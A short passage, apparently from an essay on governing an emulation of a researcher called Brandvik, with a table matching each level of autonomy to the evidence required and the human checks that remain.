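The lab can tolerate an unfaithful emulation when people will judge everything it produces. As people check less, the lab needs more evidence that the emulation is faithful, because an error can influence later steps before anyone sees it. If the emulation settles a question alone, the lab also needs evidence that the answer will be right, since a faithful copy of Brandvik could still be wrong.

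| Permitted use | Evidence the lab should have first | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting ideas | Some earlier suggestions were useful; resemblance to Brandvik is optional | Decide which ideas to pursue |
| Drafting work that people check | A clean holdout pass well above the trend baseline, and a good result on the same-problem comparison for this type of task | Check every draft, especially for Brandvik's known mistakes |
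| Working several steps unchecked | High fidelity and few errors in supervised work at the same distance from the record, without extending the curve | Answer its questions, inspect its work on a schedule and make sure they can undo its actions |
| Settling a question alone | A long record of answers to similar questions that later proved correct; no existing test can supply this for a problem that is new in kind | Keep the decision wherever that record is missing or a mistake would be irreversible |
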